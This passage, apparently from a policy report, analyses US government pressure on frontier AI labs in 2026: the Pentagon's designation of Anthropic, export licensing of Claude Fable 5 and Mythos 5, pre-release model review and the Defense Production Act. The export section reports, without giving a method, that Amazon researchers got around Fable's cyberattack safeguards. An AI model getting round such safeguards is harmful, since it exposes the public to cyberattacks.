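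The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's advocacy on AI safety. It also found that the need to act quickly justified giving notice after the exclusion. In its view, any error under the statute's own notice rules was harmless, because Anthropic later received the Pentagon's reasons and replied, and Hegseth still refused to change his mind.

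Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" meant deliberate deception, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage", and that it did not cover a supplier that honestly enforced its own terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Both rulings can stand because they apply different statutes, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower one. But on the First Amendment, the judges considered much the same events and disagreed about why the Pentagon acted.

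| Government action | What it barred | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, February 27 | Use of Anthropic's technology by any federal agency | Blocked by Judge Lin |
| Hegseth's announcement, February 27 | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | Blocked by Judge Lin |
| Designation under Section 3252 | Anthropic's products in national security systems | Set aside by Judge Lin |
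| Designation under the 2018 law | Claude in Pentagon systems, including contractors' use | Upheld 2–1, rehearing request pending |

The best argument for the Pentagon is that it cannot plan operations around software whose maker may object to them. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. The uncertainty is a sound reason to buy another company's model but a weaker reason for a designation. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, or that the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. The Pentagon replied that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. Judge Lin found existing rules that seemed to do so, and nothing in the record to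 explain why they would not be enough.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. He notes that in three major cases since 2018, the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

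If the ruling survives, a lab that refuses a term the Pentagon considers essential can lose its sales to the Pentagon and its place in contractors' Pentagon work. Those sales were small for Anthropic, but Palantir gets more than half its revenue from government, so the same designation could threaten its survival. The lawful penalty is therefore strongest against companies that already depend on defense. The government threatened Anthropic with the loss of billions through orders that Judge Lin found illegal.

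### How much the Pentagon needed Claude

For a long time Claude was the only AI model authorized for classified work. Defense One reports that Michael said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily start using other models, because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. Claude was also part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, so the line of military work Google had left in 2018 now relied partly on another lab's model.

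The break came while the Pentagon was using Claude in the war with Iran. The model summarized reports for analysts and helped staff organize logistics data, according to TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*. Ma writes that AI was also helping to identify targets. The military kept using Claude after Trump's order. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving the work to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

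Officials set a 180-day limit for removing Anthropic's products, and it ran out around September 1. Two lawyers whom Nolan quotes, Michael Endrias and Alan Rozenshtein, saw a contradiction in calling a supplier an urgent threat and then using its product for half a year. The long deadline also showed that officials expected Claude to be hard to replace.

People disagreed about how hard it would be to replace Claude. MeriTalk reports that Michael expected minimal disruption, but some users warned that it could take 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). A Reuters report in Dawn, *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*, says Pentagon staff and contractors considered Claude better than the alternatives and were reluctant to give it up. One expert in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon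 evict Claude?* worried that after the switch, people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made new ones.

By mid-June, the Pentagon had moved 67 percent of its daily AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to The Monexus' *The Pentagon's quiet AI shakeout* (2026). The figure is weak evidence because this opinion piece took it from an update on a prediction market. If it is right, the Pentagon was slightly ahead of schedule, since only about 57 percent of the allotted time had passed, though it may have started with the easiest tasks.

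The last third took longer. On September 11, after the deadline had passed, the Pentagon expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to the Korean article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), which blames the delay on the number of systems that contained Claude. The removal took about seven months, five weeks more than planned but far less than 18 months.

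The Pentagon's dependence on Claude was therefore real but temporary. The Pentagon reduced it by finding other sources, one of the ways Emerson described. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that on May 1 it signed agreements with seven companies for its classified networks. Michael told the podcast he wanted every lab on identical terms because "I need redundancy". Cold War officials could rarely replace an aircraft maker so quickly partway through a program, but OpenAI and Google already had finished models to sell.

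Even at its strongest, Anthropic had little to threaten the Pentagon with. It could not switch off the copies of Claude that the Pentagon was running, and Amodei had promised to help with the transition. But it could withhold its next model, which the government soon wanted. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, which it first released for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, soon began using Mythos while the Pentagon was still removing Claude.

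## Can export licensing give government the hold that contracts do not?

In June 2026 the US government used an export control to keep Anthropic's two most capable models off the market for 19 days, without canceling a contract. An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or technology abroad or releasing them to foreign nationals. Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department within hours, though in February it had refused the Pentagon's terms even under threat of a blacklist.

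### How a license requirement works

The Commerce Department's authority to control exports comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use them. A company must get a license before it sends certain items to places or people that the rules specify.

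BIS usually publishes a list of controlled items that applies to every company selling them. It can also use an "is informed" letter to notify a single company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of transaction. The letter is confidential, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, and it takes effect immediately, without the public comment that normally precedes a new regulation. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that they do not have to approve a letter, S&P Global (2026) reports.

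An export can take place without anything leaving the country. If a company in California shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in its office, this counts as an export to Canada under the regulations. This "deemed export" rule applies to anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

A license requirement can therefore disrupt a lab's sales at home as well as abroad. A bank in New York may employ Canadians, and the lab would need a license before those employees could use a controlled model. The lab would also need one for many of its own researchers.

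Export permission passes the tests of importance, discretion and alternatives more easily than contract money does. Only the American government can grant a lab an American export license, and "is informed" letters give officials a lot of discretion over who needs one.

### The order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

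On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes its main terms. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a license to provide either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the government had never used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. Earlier controls had mostly concerned chips and computing hardware.

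The order left Americans free to use the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, presumably because it gave American customers a reason to complain to the government. Anthropic might have been able to keep serving some companies that could vouch for their staff, but caution was reasonable because criminal penalties were possible.

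The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the flaw gave users something close to a cyber weapon. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had exposed only minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find. It argued that no developer appeared able to build perfect safeguards, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt" new releases. The company also said government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

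Dozens of security executives supported Anthropic in an open letter, describing the capability as normal in any model that can write secure code (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). Kessler later testified that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but the government has not published it, so outsiders can't judge whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic says its own tests confirmed that less capable models could do what the Amazon researchers reported. It also says the Commerce Department's AI testing center found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards were stronger than the order implied, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in making these claims.

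The government eased the restrictions in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fortune (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions, including those on Fable 5, on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1.

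For a few days, the government decided which customers could use Anthropic's most powerful model. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Hegseth had claimed a similar power over Anthropic's customers in February, but no statute supported the claim.

### What Anthropic conceded

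Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases, and accepted that it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised the government expanded early access to future models that matter for national security, faster warnings about misuse, staff for joint research and a "significant" amount of computing power for official testing. The law firm Steptoe's column, *The Weekly Inference*, describes these promises as conditions of Fable's return.

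If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic refused to change Fable when officials asked, then changed it after they took it off the market. That is power in Emerson's sense, because the government overcame resistance. But the concessions were easier for Anthropic than the ones the Pentagon had wanted. Some of them continued the company's existing work with the government, and Dario Amodei had argued days earlier that officials should be able to block dangerous models. The published commitments do not mention autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans, the subjects on which Anthropic had refused to move. The episode shows that an export control can make a lab add safeguards and share information, but it did not test whether one could make a lab give up a principle.

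Anthropic had sued the Pentagon ten days after the February orders, but in June it sent technical staff to meet Commerce officials and left it to a customer to sue. It may have expected talks to be quicker, and it did get its models back in less than three weeks. But it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Semafor pointed out that this is hard to do at a valuation near $1 trillion while a key product is off the market. A long lawsuit is easier for a company to endure when the dispute is over a small contract than when it is over its main product.

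### What could a suspension cost?

Anthropic has not published how much revenue it lost, but a hypothetical calculation can give a sense of scale. Nolan reports that its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up about 47 percent from the second. This implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, and *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) gives the same figure. That averages $127 million a day over the quarter's 91 days.

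At that rate, Anthropic takes in $2.4 billion in 19 days. If the suspended models would have brought in 8.3 percent of that, and Anthropic lost all of their revenue, the loss would equal the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. Even at 0.1 percent, the loss would exceed the $2 million that the Pentagon had committed when it signed.

The same calculation for other quarters shows how the company's growth changed its exposure. The last column gives the share of revenue that the suspended products would need to earn for a 19-day suspension to cost $200 million.

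| Quarter | Revenue | Revenue in 19 days | Share needed to lose $200 million | Source for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | $1.4 billion | $290 million | 69% | Nolan |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.7 billion | $990 million | 20% | Williams |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.6 billion | $2.4 billion | 8% | Williams |
| Third quarter 2026 | $17 billion | $3.5 billion | 6% | Nolan |

Anthropic may have lost much less in June than the calculation suggests. Customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or another older model, so Anthropic lost only the difference between what they would have spent on Fable and what they spent instead. Many subscribers pay a flat fee that covers several models, so Anthropic lost their money only if they canceled. Fable had also been on sale for just three days, and *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, from Weiss Ratings' investor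 newsletter, argues that customers had not had time to build their work around it. An order against a model that companies had used for a year would probably do more damage.

The loss could also be larger, because customers may not trust a product that can disappear overnight. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, said it had instantly lost the newest tool at the center of its development work and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion was asking a court for help, so it had a motive to make the harm sound severe. But a company worried about losing access might split its spending between Anthropic and a competitor, and Anthropic would not regain that revenue on July 1.

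Investors could react the same way. If fear of another suspension cut Anthropic's $965 billion valuation by a hypothetical 1 percent, its shareholders would lose about $9.7 billion, 48 times the ceiling of the Pentagon agreement. The company warned in its prospectus that the government could take similar actions again and that these could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

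Anthropic's results do not show which effect was stronger. Nearly all of the suspension fell in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled, so any immediate loss was small compared with the company's growth. A loss of customer trust could explain why growth slowed in the third quarter, but growth that fast was bound to slow eventually. Williams calls the reason for the slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances.

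### Why success adds to the exposure

Commercial revenue makes a lab less vulnerable to losing a government contract, but it also increases what the lab can lose if an export order blocks its sales. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, and so did the amount it could lose in a 19-day suspension of everything it sells.

Most Cold War companies were less exposed to such an order. AT&T earned its money mainly from telephone service inside the United States, which a limit on exports would barely have affected. Lockheed Martin needs government approval to sell weapons abroad, but its largest customer by far is the US government. Frontier labs, by contrast, sell the same models to people all over the world.

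OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from a few models, so an order against the newest one affects a large part of their business. Alphabet is less exposed because it would still have Google's advertising revenue if the government suspended a Gemini model.

A lab could reduce its exposure by checking its users' nationality, because a similar order would then cost it only its sales to foreign nationals. If those were 40 percent of the suspended models' sales, then at Anthropic's second-quarter pace the models would have to bring in about 21 percent of revenue, instead of 8 percent, before a 19-day suspension cost $200 million. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* tells AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls. The checks would be a burden, though, and would not help a lab's foreign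 customers or foreign staff.

Restrictions on staff may be a harder problem for a lab than the loss of a buyer, because it can find another buyer for its model faster than it can replace a large part of its research team. Lutnick's order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so some of the researchers best able to repair the safeguards could have lost access to the models. Rozenshtein thinks lasting controls of this kind would make it very difficult for American labs to hire the foreign talent they need.

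### Is using a model an export?

The government's legal position was weakest on what Anthropic had exported. When someone in Canada sends Claude a question and gets an answer, the model stays on a server, often in the United States. The user never receives the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could run a copy.

For years, BIS had said that using software over the internet in this way was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have widely relied on and that were still on the agency's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already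 had that power.

The government could answer that repeated use gives away the technology. A foreign competitor can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese labs do this. The Harvard Law Review essay finds the argument weak because of how the regulations treat ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rule on deemed exports still does not cover that version.

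Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. If an answer from Claude contains the information someone needs to build a controlled cyber weapon, the answer itself might count as technology, and the user certainly receives it. That could justify controls on dangerous answers, but a ban on every answer to every foreigner is harder to justify this way. For that, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the fact in dispute.

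The provisions that Lutnick cited also don't fully fit the order. One concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia, yet the order applied to a Canadian writing legal software. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Mayer Brown grants that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Loveless, an export lawyer, makes the case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model, like many controlled items, has both civilian and military uses.

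Legion challenged the order on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington, in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. The company argued that existing law does not let the Commerce Department treat access to a hosted model as an export, and that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and two other statutes. It asked the court for a preliminary injunction and to throw out the order, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which left the court little to block, and no ruling appears to have followed.

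The legal question therefore remains open, and the uncertainty helps the government. A lab that believes a future order is illegal can ignore it and risk prosecution, or obey and lose sales while it sues. A court could also rule for a customer like Legion without removing the threat to a lab's foreign employees. Some of them work directly with model weights, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest case of technology under the regulations.

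### Political and economic limits

An agency that restricts a popular product draws criticism in Congress. At a House hearing in July, the senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. BIS had reason to listen because it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Kessler nevertheless said labs now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the administration's voluntary framework for showing it models before release.

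Congress could also strengthen those tools. If the Remote Access Security Act became law, Legion's main argument would be much harder to make. A published rule with technical thresholds would also be easier to defend in court, but it would apply to all developers and leave officials less room to single out one lab.

Economic costs limit how long the government can keep a leading model off the market. Companies use these models to find flaws in their own software, so the order took a tool from defenders as well as attackers. Axios reports that the order also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. The government restored Mythos first to organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure, which suggests the order hurt the government too.

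Foreign customers may also look for suppliers that Washington cannot block. inno3, a French consultancy, warned that any organization relying on a closed model under US jurisdiction now depends on an administrative decision for continued access. Such an organization could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. David Linthicum, a technology analyst quoted by Roytburg, noted that China has its own models but Europe has no real answer. European customers might therefore complain but keep buying American models for some time.

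These harms depend on how many labs an order covers. When the government suspended only Anthropic's newest models, many customers could turn to OpenAI or Google, so most of the business Anthropic lost could stay with American companies. Suspending every American frontier model would send foreign customers to Chinese suppliers and deprive American companies of tools they use every day. A threat against one lab is therefore much more credible, and it frightens that lab more because its competitors could keep selling.

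## Can control over model releases and emergency powers replace contract income?

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's export order against Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The order promises no contracts and sets no penalty for declining, but officials have still gained influence over when the labs release new models and which customers get them first.

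### What the June order asks for

The procedure appears in section 3 of the order, which the government published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026):

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) tests models' hacking abilities against classified benchmarks and decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
2. The developer of such a model gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
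3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

In Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, the law professor J. Benton Heath points out that the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though many people took them to be a wait before public release. He also notes that the order sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model to themselves. The government and a lab could agree never to release it more widely.

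Section 3 also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Heath thinks the administration had little choice. The order doesn't rely on any particular statute, and he expects that courts would quickly block a permit system that no statute authorized.

The companies had also resisted an earlier version. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that in May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony, then dropped the draft after a few last-minute calls. According to Heath, the government had originally planned a 90-day review, and cutting it to 30 days was critical to winning over skeptical companies.

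Delaying a model's release could cost a lab substantial revenue. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in September 2026. If a new model would raise that by a hypothetical 5 percent, waiting 30 days to sell it would cost about $205 million, slightly more than the ceiling of OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon agreement. Waiting 90 days would cost about $616 million. A review need not delay a release if the lab hands over the model while still running its own tests. But a lab that has to wait while a competitor sells may lose some customers for good.

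### How a voluntary review came to resemble licensing

Adam Conner (2026) of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, argues in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that the government now has a "de facto" licensing system for frontier models. He gives his evidence in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Conner's main example is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On June 26, two weeks after the export order against Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone but was limiting it at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch. Conner grants that no single step amounts to licensing, but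 through these steps together, officials were setting the standard a model had to meet, deciding who could have it early, and telling the company when it could sell to the public.

OpenAI gave up something it wanted, which is a sign of another party's power in Emerson's account, but the concession was small because the delay lasted only about two weeks. Conner infers from the timing that OpenAI feared the same treatment as Anthropic. It may also have wanted goodwill, or agreed that the model needed care. Whatever the motive, OpenAI's small income from defense contracts does not explain the delay well.

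People with quite different politics had expected something like this. Kristian Stout welcomed the order's voluntary design in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), but warned on the day of the signing that classified benchmarks could turn into gatekeeping and give future administrations too much leverage over developers. Dean Ball, a former adviser in the Trump White House, had argued early in June that the order really created an involuntary preapproval system. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited release, he wrote that events had proved him right.

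CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026) that administration officials had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves, often including major business customers. A White House official, however, told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

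Legally, the official has a point, since no federal statute forbids a lab to release a covered model without a review. But a lab that ignored the framework would risk another export order, and that risk gives officials' requests most of their force. Control over releases is therefore mostly another use of the export power, whose legal basis is unsettled. If a court ruled that export law does not cover models running on a company's own servers, labs could decline the review much more easily.

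### The framework nobody outside has seen

Officials finished the framework by their August 1 deadline but did not publish it. One told Axios that it was unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group argues that companies cannot know what the rules require, that those left out cannot learn why, and that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify".

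On October 30 the government refused to release anything, despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter and list of withheld records. In the letter, the government warns that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It invokes an exemption for classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August.

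The list includes the seven-page framework itself and 28 messages to AI labs between June 25 and September 17. According to the government, these messages named the trusted partners it had cleared to use a model before release. Officials drew the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the White House's cyber office.

That is more than two messages a week, starting five weeks before the framework was finished. "Cleared" may mean only that officials accepted names the labs had proposed. But when a government receives lists of a lab's customers and says which of them may have the lab's newest product first, that is closer to licensing than the White House's denial suggests. No Cold War contractor needed this kind of permission to serve its civilian customers. AT&T, for example, did not have to send subscribers' names to Washington before connecting their telephones.

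Conner's open questions about the framework include which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether a participating lab may still share a model with foreign governments.

### Who gains from official discretion?

Heath's explanation starts from the idea of a chokepoint, which he takes from political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A chokepoint is a place in a network that money, goods or information must pass through, so whoever controls it can decide who gets through. Heath argues that the second Trump administration governs by collecting chokepoints and using them to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules, with as little formal rulemaking and judicial review as possible. Early access to a frontier model would be one such chokepoint.

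Heath sees the leading labs as potential beneficiaries as well as victims. They have bet billions of dollars on AI and would like protection from anyone who might overtake them. A lab that helps choose the trusted partners and write the selection rules gains a privileged position and some of the government's legitimacy. Smaller companies get no criteria to meet. Heath cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which, within a day of the order, advised clients to approach agencies "proactively" about becoming trusted partners.

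Writing before the export order, Heath expected discretion to suit insiders as long as they felt sure of their influence. That confidence did not last long. By the end of June, some people in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The calls that sank the May draft had shown how much influence the companies had as a group, but that influence didn't stop officials from acting against Anthropic alone in June.

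The White House also does not control every benefit that might attract a lab to the arrangement. In July it launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share information about software flaws. According to Protect Democracy, companies rely on a 2015 law for protection from lawsuits over what they share there. Only Congress can extend that protection, and it let the protection lapse for about six weeks in the fall of 2025.

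Other critics think the order gives officials too little power. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that it provides a framework for real regulation but fails to make it mandatory. In a shorter version with the same title (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), that framework is mainly the benchmark, which could show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Biden's 2023 order had nothing as robust. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

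The order is weak as safety regulation for the reason these critics give. A developer could ignore it, however dangerous its model, if it had few customers and little to fear from an export order. The pressure is strongest on labs with large sales to protect.

### Published rules and the cost of following them

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing severe risks, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours. Neither law requires a lab to get an official's approval before it releases a model.

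A lab that publishes its plan and reports on time has little reason to court officials in California or New York, because it must obey the law but isn't waiting for a favor they could refuse. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

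New York's law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic took in that much in less than three days. The private sales that let a lab do without the Pentagon's money therefore also bring it under the law, while a smaller company with an equally capable model could avoid the same duties.

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, although Charlie Bullock, who analyzed it for the Institute for Law & AI, sees legal obstacles to carrying it out. If federal officials overcame those obstacles and Congress passed no federal laws to replace the state ones, the labs would have fewer published rules to follow and would depend more on officials' goodwill.

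Conner worries that the federal arrangement lets officials treat competitors differently. A president could secretly hold back one lab's model and let through a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. Conner thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to give presidents an explicit, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

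Courts can already stop some abuses. In August, Judge Lin found the government's actions against Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). She had written orders to examine, but a lab that agrees to a request over the phone has no order to challenge. A voluntary arrangement can therefore be harder to fight in court than a compulsory one.

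Formal licensing would bring its own legal difficulties. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether a model's weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. Those protections would make it harder for the government to use a license as leverage over a lab.

### The Defense Production Act

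Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles are still in use, and they give the president different kinds of power over a company.

Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the president can require a company to accept government orders that it is able to fill, and to fill them before anyone else's. He can also direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The government pays for what it orders, and the act protects the company from lawsuits by customers whose orders it delays to comply.

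This is a power to command, so commercial revenue gives a lab no protection, though it may help pay for lawyers.

In February 2026, Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its two restrictions. The government later designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Willkie (2026), a law firm advising contractors, wrote that this appeared to be a step back from the threat, since the act would "theoretically" have let the president compel use of Claude on the government's own terms. The government never issued such an order, so no court has ruled on whether it could.

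There are good reasons to doubt that the government could use Title I of the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders for something a company sells, and Anthropic did not sell Claude to anyone for that use. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a supplier may reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if it doesn't supply the item. The government could answer that the statute is broader than these rules, which the executive branch wrote and can rewrite. It could also argue that a limit on how a buyer uses a product is not a term of sale in the ordinary sense.

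Since Anthropic's limits were contractual, officials might have needed only to override the contract and keep using the model they had. Making Anthropic train a model that refused fewer requests would be a much larger demand, because its engineers would have to create something the company had never offered. Such an order might also violate the First Amendment if training choices are a form of expression, which courts have not settled. Officials would have trouble telling whether reluctant engineers had done the work well.

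Willkie advises companies to weigh these risks before pursuing government work. Some may decide to avoid the Pentagon, which would make the threat self-defeating as a way to build dependence, although Title I could still apply to them.

Title III is the part of the Defense Production Act most like a contract. It allows the government to expand production through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and commitments to buy. A company that came to rely on this support would depend on the government much as the contractor argument describes. Anthropic has large cash reserves and little use for a government loan to develop a model, but a lab that could no longer raise money from investors might need one.

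Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government gather information by demanding records and testimony and by inspecting premises. According to the Cairo Review essay, Biden's 2023 order used the act to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests and large computing clusters. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, so the reporting never became routine. The essay argues that the order still established the principle that frontier models are a national security matter on which the state may demand information.

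Reporting is a small burden for a lab compared with losing a product, but it helps officials apply other kinds of pressure. If they know in March that a lab plans to release a model in June, they have three months to ask for changes.

Title VII also gives competitors that join government-sponsored agreements a defense against antitrust claims. Labs that want to coordinate on safety might value that protection, which no investor or customer can provide.

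### Would a high valuation prevent seizure?

If every other form of pressure failed, the government could try to take over a lab. The Constitution would require it to pay "just compensation," which seems to give a valuable company some protection. Each new private customer raises a lab's value and therefore the cost of seizing it. Anthropic's target valuation for its stock offering is $1.4 trillion, about one and a half times what the administration sought for all of defense in fiscal 2026. Few Cold War contractors were as expensive relative to the budget of the department that bought from them.

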